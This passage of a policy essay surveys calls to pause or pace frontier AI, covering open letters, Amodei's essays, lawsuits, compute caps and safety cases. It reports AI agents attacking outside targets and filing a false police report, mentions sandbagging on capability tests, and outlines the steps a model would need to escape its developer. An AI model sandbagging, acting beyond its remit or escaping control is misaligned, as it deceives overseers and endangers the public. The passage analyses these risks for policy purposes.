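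Steel objects more generally that when all four of Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is easy and most other rules would give the same answer. So the principle offers little help with real policy, which nearly always involves hard trade-offs. AI seems to involve them too, mainly because of the second condition.

### The two principles in AI policy since 2025

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make the fullest legal case for precaution. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges governments to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk is real. They note that small island states faced the same kind of disagreement over climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told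 negotiators, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Some scholars would also move the burden of proof to developers, who hold most of the information about their own systems. They admit that this reading has too little international support so far, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to infer a reversed burden from the precautionary principle. Other scholars doubt that the principle is general law outside environmental matters. The duty to take the risk seriously therefore has stronger legal support than any duty to stop.

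On the proactionary side, President Donald Trump signed an order in January 2025 revoking earlier AI policies it called barriers to American innovation. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which is close to Fuller's view of risk. The founders of Mechanize put the burden of proof where More does when they demand testable predictions from people who expect doom. The Trump administration has not always followed the proactionary principle. For example, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

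Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would put something like the Wingspread burden of proof into American law. Druzin and colleagues would similarly place the burden before a product reaches the market.

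## Calls to halt frontier AI because alignment is unsolved

Most people who have asked AI developers to stop have given several reasons at once, so someone who fears for their job and someone who fears extinction can sign the same letter. We can tell how far a call rests on a lack of assurance by asking how much of it would remain if a developer could show that its next system was aligned. A call with no other basis would lapse, but one that also cited jobs or propaganda would partly stand.

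### The letter and the article of March 2023

The first call to attract worldwide attention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. The letter asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. It also said that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

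The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. Proof of alignment would do little about the first two, but the letter's demand still rests on a safety standard. Developers should build powerful systems only when people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and larger possible effects should require more confidence. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

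A footnote claims ample legal precedent for requiring safety beyond a reasonable doubt, but the example it gives is the OECD's AI principles, which require only that systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. That is a weaker standard. An operation that kills 2% of patients may be a reasonable risk for someone who would otherwise die, but it is not safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

According to Business Insider, 1,125 people signed the letter early on, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, and the total later reached 31,810. The letter had more effect on politicians than on the companies it addressed. No leading lab paused, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, the month the letter came out. A dozen members of the European Parliament responded by calling for a world summit on AI.

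Yudkowsky refused to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that the pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. To prevent such runs, he wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if necessary and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

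Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a halt almost entirely because developers had no assurance that their systems would be safe. He expected a system smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, to kill everyone. He wrote in TIME that if the field were held to the engineering standards for a bridge carrying a couple of thousand cars, it would be shut down the next day. He also raised the possibility that a model was self-aware, but mainly as further evidence that developers did not know what they were making.

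Yudkowsky asked only for a system that would not kill literally everyone, and he thought that could take 30 years. The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" set a stricter standard, safety beyond a reasonable doubt, but called for a pause of six months where he called for decades, because they disagreed about how long it would take to make AI safe enough.

One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing, compared the clip to the disaster satire *Don't Look Up*, and hoped people would heed the warning this time. Another was alarmed that a prominent writer wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The enforcement proposal drew attention away from the alignment argument, and it is also the part that would fail Steel's consistency test.

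### A movement, a book and a statement

PauseAI, founded by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma in spring 2023, is a protest movement built around this demand. It wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It cites the risks of extinction, cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost jobs. The movement relies on volunteers rather than famous signatories, and its protests have mostly been small. Its most visible success came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about publishing safety information. The letter was about transparency, and no government has agreed to a pause.

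The next month Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a treaty that stops work towards superintelligence in every country, with international monitoring of advanced computer chips. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot choose what the systems end up wanting. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no energy. A superintelligence might likewise pursue something only loosely related to what its developers rewarded, and use up what people need to live. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the security technologist Schneier endorsed the book, which became a bestseller.

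The title makes a much stronger claim than the argument for a halt requires, which is only that nobody can give assurance that the system would be safe. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at 20% rejects the title's claim but may still want a halt. Critics such as Barnett and colleagues mostly attack the prediction of doom. If they are right, the danger is smaller, and perhaps small enough to accept, but they have not given assurance that the system would be safe.

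The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Its more than 134,000 signatories include Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as well as former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

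Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement does not name a model or specify a duration. It also does not restrict current systems. That made it easier to sign, but also easier for developers to ignore, because nobody can say when an ordinary training run becomes the development of superintelligence. No government adopted the prohibition.

| Call | Missing assurance | Misuse or security | Jobs | Who should decide |
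|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter | Yes | Propaganda | Yes | Not "unelected tech leaders" |
| The TIME article | Yes | No | No | No |
| PauseAI | Yes | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Yes | Democratic control |
| The 2025 book | Yes | No | No | No |
| The 2025 statement | Yes | National security | Yes | Strong public buy-in |

Solving alignment would not answer the objections in the last two columns, and could make them more pressing. A system that reliably does what its owner intends will also do so for an owner who wants to dismiss a workforce or stay in power illegitimately. Many people signed for those reasons and would still object if a developer met the safety standard.

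### "Until solved" and "never"

Yudkowsky and Soares, PauseAI, and the signatories of the 2025 statement want a halt until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Yampolskiy thinks people should never build it, because he believes nobody can control it. Stop AI, a Californian protest group, demands a permanent ban on general-purpose models and the destruction of existing ones.

People who want to halt frontier AI until alignment is solved would at first want the same law as people who want to halt it permanently, but the two groups would spend the following years differently. The first group would have a strong reason to fund alignment research, because solving alignment would allow the halt to end, while the second would have little use for it except to make existing systems safer.

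Some critics think a temporary halt would become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on faster chips and growing investment, and that a pause would drive investors away, leaving only the slow improvement of chips. On this view, never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey with the 14.4% average, finds it strange to worry that a halt would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares this to a person on fire refusing water in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people won't forget about it. She also suspects that people with this worry trust their present selves more than whoever would decide later.

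American nuclear power is some evidence for critics who think AI development would not recover from a halt. Reactor orders collapsed in the 1970s, and utilities ordered very few in the decades that followed. But utilities could burn coal and gas instead, and there is no such substitute for what people hope to get from superintelligence. Interest would probably survive a long halt, although investment might take years to recover.

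### Accepting the danger but not stopping alone

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety work, agreed with most of the premises behind calls for a halt. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed the financial interest. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people built transformative AI soon, on something like the current path. If it were up to him, the whole world would pause at once, possibly for decades.

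He had doubts about the partial pause that campaigners might get instead. Researchers could move to countries without the rule. A ban on large training runs might still let companies improve chips and algorithms, so progress might jump when the ban ended. Badly written rules might constrain only conscientious developers. He would still have welcomed an American moratorium with broad public support, even before other countries agreed to join, but not one that relied on executive orders the next president would probably cancel. In the meantime he favoured if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have stated safeguards in place before its models reach a stated capability. People who disagreed about the danger could all support such commitments.

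In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument about individual companies. He opposed "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy in which worried developers stop work and warn the public whether or not anyone else stops. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both fail, he wants to leave room for the careful companies to get ahead, spend their lead on safety, and release just before a careless rival catches up.

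Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the plan of people who simply want to win the race, because both groups think they are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, adds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, which makes the practical difference between them smaller than it looks.

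In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics writer Nicholas Decker argues that competition is a reason to keep building frontier AI. Precautions such as extra monitoring take money and time, which only a company with a lead can spare. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

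The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he describes a company that stops training frontier models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. He also argues that promising to pause only if others do is not just an easier version of this, since the company would have to judge ambiguous evidence about its rivals before acting. Decker's objection still applies to the months of lead the company would lose, but the company would learn whether its rivals would follow, which nobody knows now.

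### From pausing to pacing

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories' main concern was that AI that automates AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

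Amodei signed, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, commented that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. First, since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

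He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the pace, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

### What to do with the time

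Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive, cheat or attack computers. Alignment research tries to prevent such behavior, but nobody could study it in systems too weak to produce it. He compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

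In the break-even calculation, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls in the meantime, and Amodei is saying that waiting in 2023 would not have reduced it much. He thinks this has changed because current models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can find out why, test remedies and see whether they work on the next model. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could therefore reduce the danger greatly.

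Some people who were worried about AI in 2023 thought a pause would have given researchers time for useful work. Karnofsky wrote that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and the open letter proposed work that needed no stronger model, such as setting up regulators, auditing systems and tracking large amounts of computing power. Three years later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacked the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Some of those tools could have been developed during a pause in 2023.

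More capable models will usually teach researchers more, so the argument by itself always favours pausing one generation later. Amodei could answer that companies and governments will tolerate only limited delay, and should save it for when it helps most. That is sensible if they can recognise the right moment, and if the models by then are not so good at hiding their faults that the lessons are misleading.

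People who want a halt also doubt that a year or two is enough. The forecaster Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

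The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, but he thinks the driver should stop. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85, because Anthropic's first experiment with a waiting period lasts only 14 days. The comparison assumes that the driver gains nothing by moving. Amodei would dispute this, since he expects to learn about the danger by approaching it slowly.

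In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

So he accepts that an unreachable safety standard argues for not building, at least if the standard is permanently out of reach. But under his rule Anthropic stops when it believes safe AI is impossible, while under the halt advocates' rule it stops until somebody can show that a particular system is safe. The rules conflict for a developer who believes safe AI is possible but cannot yet demonstrate it. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was in roughly that position over the summer.

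### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups took the demand to a court in San Francisco, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The other plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

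EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best ones they had when the complaint was filed. The plaintiffs also want to bar the companies from letting AI systems run research into more capable successors.

In their complaint, the plaintiffs rely heavily on the claim that the companies know they have no reliable method of controlling their systems. They point to the Hugging Face attack and to an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. They quote the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite the danger that people will use AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which an aligned model could still help with unless its developer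 prevented it.

Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs argue the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. The plaintiffs also say they have had to divert resources from other work. California lets private groups sue under the law they are using only if they have lost money or property, and the state's highest court accepted in 2023 that staff time spent responding to a threat can count as such a loss.

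Even a complete victory would produce the kind of partial pause that worried Karnofsky, because it would bind only five groups of companies and developers elsewhere could carry on. The systems behind the incidents in the complaint would also stay in service, since the request covers only more capable ones.

Some of the same companies also face the opposite accusation. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they illegally restrained competition by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei had warned that, for this reason, some forms of coordination would need government support.

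### Regulatory capture and the Cold War

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually by making it harder for others to compete. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to achieve this, and made the same charge against Amodei's November plan. The charge is plausible for licences, audits and embedded evaluators, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a new rival. It is weaker against a halt, which would stop the leading companies from selling anything better than they have now. The charge is also about motives, and a company can profit from a rule that the public needs. Many people without shares in an AI company have asked for stricter rules than Amodei has.

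Beijing described the September calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. His plan combines cooperation with China on safety and continued limits on the chips it can buy. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should help with a plan partly meant to protect the American lead.

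Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed Amodei's call, but John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that this hardly mattered while both governments had such strong incentives to continue. He said a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. Later that month the White House announced an accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, that asked companies to commission outside safety checks but set no mandatory timetable and no penalties.

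Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if a halt began in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. Lifland proposes pausing first and negotiating afterwards to show this, which would mean giving up some of the lead that Amodei wants to keep.

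## Limiting AI capability to what can be assured

People who accept that the most advanced AI cannot yet meet its safety standard may still want to build the strongest system that can. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on how developers build their systems, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that good choices could make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it, but agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems.

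Developers who build only what they can show to be safe need a way to tell how capable a system can be before they can no longer show this. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says safe development depends on how well people can make new capabilities safe, judge their risks, and hold development back when necessary. A capability cap holds development back, but people who judge the risks badly will set it at the wrong level.

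### If-then commitments

A developer making an if-then commitment first names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. It then lists the safeguards that a model with that capability would need, perhaps filters that block requests about pathogens and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. It tests each new model for the capability, and if a model has it, the developer holds that model back until the safeguards are ready.

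Such a promise has no effect until a model crosses the threshold. But if one does and nobody knows how to build the safeguards, the commitment requires a halt. Amodei wants the law to work this way too. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he called for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects contested judgment calls because the science of assessing risk is immature.

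Capability tests are uncertain, so a developer has to act before a test shows the dangerous level. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a model becomes dangerous at 100 points. Tests understate its ability by up to 15 points, because users will find better prompts and tools than the testers had. Models also gain up to 20 points between one round of tests and the next. If the developer waits for a score of 100, a model that scores 99 could really be at 114, and the developer could have a model at 134 before the next tests. To be sure of staying below 100, it has to act at a score of 65.

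The margin has to grow as progress speeds up. This autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If models gained 40 points between tests instead of 20, the developer would have to act at 45 or test twice as often. If a model can recognise a capability test and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging, nobody knows how large the error is or what margin would be enough.

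### Arguing that a model is too weak to do serious harm

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted safety case arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to support today because the developer does not need to know the system's goals.

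To make an inability argument, the developer lists the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and breaks each one into steps. It then tests whether the system fails at some necessary step, even when testers give it tools and hints. For example, a model trying to escape might have to copy itself out of the company, find computers to run on, pay for them, and avoid being noticed. Suppose it succeeds at the copying in 1% of attempts and at each of the other three steps in half. It would complete the escape about once in 800 attempts.

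This argument stops holding as models improve, and it can fail suddenly. If the next model succeeds at the copying 40% of the time and at each of the other steps 90% of the time, it would escape in about 29% of attempts. METR's view that Anthropic's models posed little risk in July rested mainly on the models' limited capability. A developer also has to repeat the tests on an old model when somebody gives it better tools. Once the inability argument fails, the developer has to rely on controls or the model's trustworthiness, and the evidence for those is much weaker.

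In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against using safety cases as the main brake on AI development, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover predicts that companies would instead submit complicated arguments that auditors could judge only by intuition, under heavy pressure to approve them, and that dangerous models would go ahead with official approval. A supporter of safety cases could answer that auditors should reject any case they find unconvincing, since that is the purpose of a safety standard. That is right as a rule, but Westover's prediction is that auditors would not follow it with billions of dollars at stake.

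Westover also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may be slower than the driver thinks. Rivals may not believe a company that promises to stop later, but they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now.

### Limits on computing power

Regulators can measure computing power much more easily than capability. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and inspectors can count the arithmetic operations the chips perform (floating-point operations, or FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes training limits as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous. Several treaty drafts go further and cap computing power itself.

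In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI propose banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. These limits are low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another like it, though people could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

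The campaign group ControlAI set a looser limit in its plan *A Narrow Path*. So did the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre would also cap a finished system's speed at roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips. The table includes an older draft by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The figures for ControlAI's plan come from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals.

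| Proposal | Training banned above | Extra rules above | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (reporting only) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model |

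The 2023 and 2025 drafts ban training above the same number, but that number did not mean the same thing two years later. Researchers keep finding better training methods, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. A run at the limit in 2025 would therefore have been worth one nine times larger in 2023. A fixed limit of 10²⁴ would loosen like this:

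| Years after the limit is set | What a run at the limit is worth, in first-year FLOP | Limit needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

At this rate, a model trained just under the limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After a little over six years, the strictest limit in the drafts would allow as much as the loosest ones do now. ControlAI wants its measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. If the trend somehow lasted that long, a fixed limit would by then allow about 3.5 billion times as much as at the start.

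Regulators could lower the limit every year, and Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to meet in Geneva at least annually to review it. But regulators would soon have to monitor much smaller machines. Sixteen H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days after four years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of average progress at once.

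For this reason their draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. They think such bans are normally a bad idea but see this one as unavoidable, since a limit on computing power alone would let progress continue through better methods. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that the permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make the ban easier to police, but a few people working secretly could still make a discovery.

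ControlAI's plan includes a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. To avoid banning ordinary software, the ban covers only systems that developers find by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. A reader pointed out that this describes nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT.

These plans would also leave the chips in place. If a government abandoned the agreement, it might be able to build a superintelligence before others could react. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would extend the time others have to react to perhaps a decade or more. They chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI.

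### Harm inside the company, and waiting periods

A model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. Thieves might copy the model or the methods behind it and use them without safeguards. Westover adds that rules that apply only at release give companies a reason to keep their best models to themselves, and the public will know less about what AI can do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating a developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret methods and guards against sabotage by its own staff. Such rules could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year.

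Amodei's proposed law would also require developers to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block either step. He is especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Companies have long used AI for small parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei says models may soon be able to build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and he thinks it would be dangerous to let them.

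To prevent this, he proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait matters most when progress is fastest. Suppose the first model in a series takes 180 days to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. Ten generations would take just under a year, and the last five would take only 11 days. If each model had to be held for 14 days before it could be used to build the next, the last five would take about 80 days. With a 60-day wait, they would take more than 300.

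Real delays would be shorter, because a company's older models would keep working during the wait. Lifland's group estimates that a rule of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate assumes the rule covers every small improvement. If it covered only large ones, a company could avoid it by improving its models a little at a time.

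Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout, it would delay full automation by about two weeks. Häggström calculates that if people were six model generations from losing control, the 14-day wait would give them 84 more days. By the same calculation, a wait of 60 to 90 days would give them 12 to 18 more months.

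Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continued. Both could be right, since a delay can reduce a company's lead without slowing the technology much.

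Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different limit, on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, a company that now uses 64% of its computing power this way would have to move most of that share to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

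None of these delays requires a developer to show by the end that its system is safe, so Amodei's plan needs the power to block models as well as the waiting period.

### Designs meant to be easier to assure

Another approach is to build systems whose safety is easier to show. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published one such plan in 2023, which Finke (2026) summarises in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Developers would first train a neural network as they do now. They would then extract the method it had learned, using tools for looking inside the network, rewrite that method as ordinary code, and attach a mathematical proof that the code meets a stated safety requirement. A simple program could check the proof, so the user would not have to trust the AI that found the method.

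Limiting AI capability to what can be assured could work well for a narrow job, such as controlling an insulin pump that must never exceed a certain dose. A general assistant still lacks the exact specification that a proof needs, and extracting everything a large model has learned is well beyond current tools.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a precise description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI stays within them. The proof can only be as good as the model. A flawless proof about the Castle Bravo bomb would still have given the wrong size for the explosion if it had relied on what the bomb's designers believed about lithium.

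In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Developers would train it to form theories about what it observes and to answer questions with probabilities, rather than to imitate people or please them. It could help scientists and also supervise AI agents, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

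Having no goals would make such a system safer if developers could confirm it, but confirming it would again require looking inside the system or testing it. A user could also turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and then carrying out the answers. And many customers pay for AI because it does things for them.

Aguirre's plan would give companies a reason to build more limited systems. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault. They could avoid this strict liability with a safety case showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, and a Scientist AI might count as passive.

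### The benefits lost above the cap

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If those cures require general systems far more capable than today's, a cap on capability would delay them about as long as a halt would.

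But many useful systems are small. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes and helped win its makers a Nobel Prize, took a few times 10²¹ operations to train by one estimate. That is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. They also want explicit exemptions for safe systems built for a particular purpose, such as self-driving cars.

How much a capability cap would sacrifice depends on how many of AI's benefits need general systems. If narrow systems could prevent half of the deaths that advanced AI would, a year's delay under a cap that allowed narrow systems would break even if it cut extinction risk by about 0.37 percentage points, rather than 0.73.

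## Conditions for resuming after a halt

Some people want to halt AI development because nobody can show that the next system is safe. They should be able to say what evidence would be enough, since a halt justified by missing evidence ought to end once that evidence exists. When they can't, critics suspect that the halt would be permanent.

The suspicion can be unfair. A mathematician can see that a proof fails without knowing what a correct one would look like, and still accept a correct one if somebody finds it. Supporters of a halt can say the same about safety if experts would recognise a convincing safety case for superintelligence. Westover doubts that they would, and expects auditors to rely on intuition instead.

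A halt can end in stages. In his paper on how an international agreement to limit AI might end, Finke uses "relaxation condition" for any event or finding that lets the parties loosen a limit, and "termination condition" for one that ends the agreement permanently. He imagines a cap on computing power that rises in steps.

### What four proposals would accept

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months and set a standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. It left open what should happen if the six months ended before anyone had written the protocols for meeting that standard, which was the likely outcome. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that its proposed governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A lab could have honoured the pause and then resumed with no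 protocol in place. The FAQ also reassured readers that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but they might have done so during a pause long enough to finish the work.

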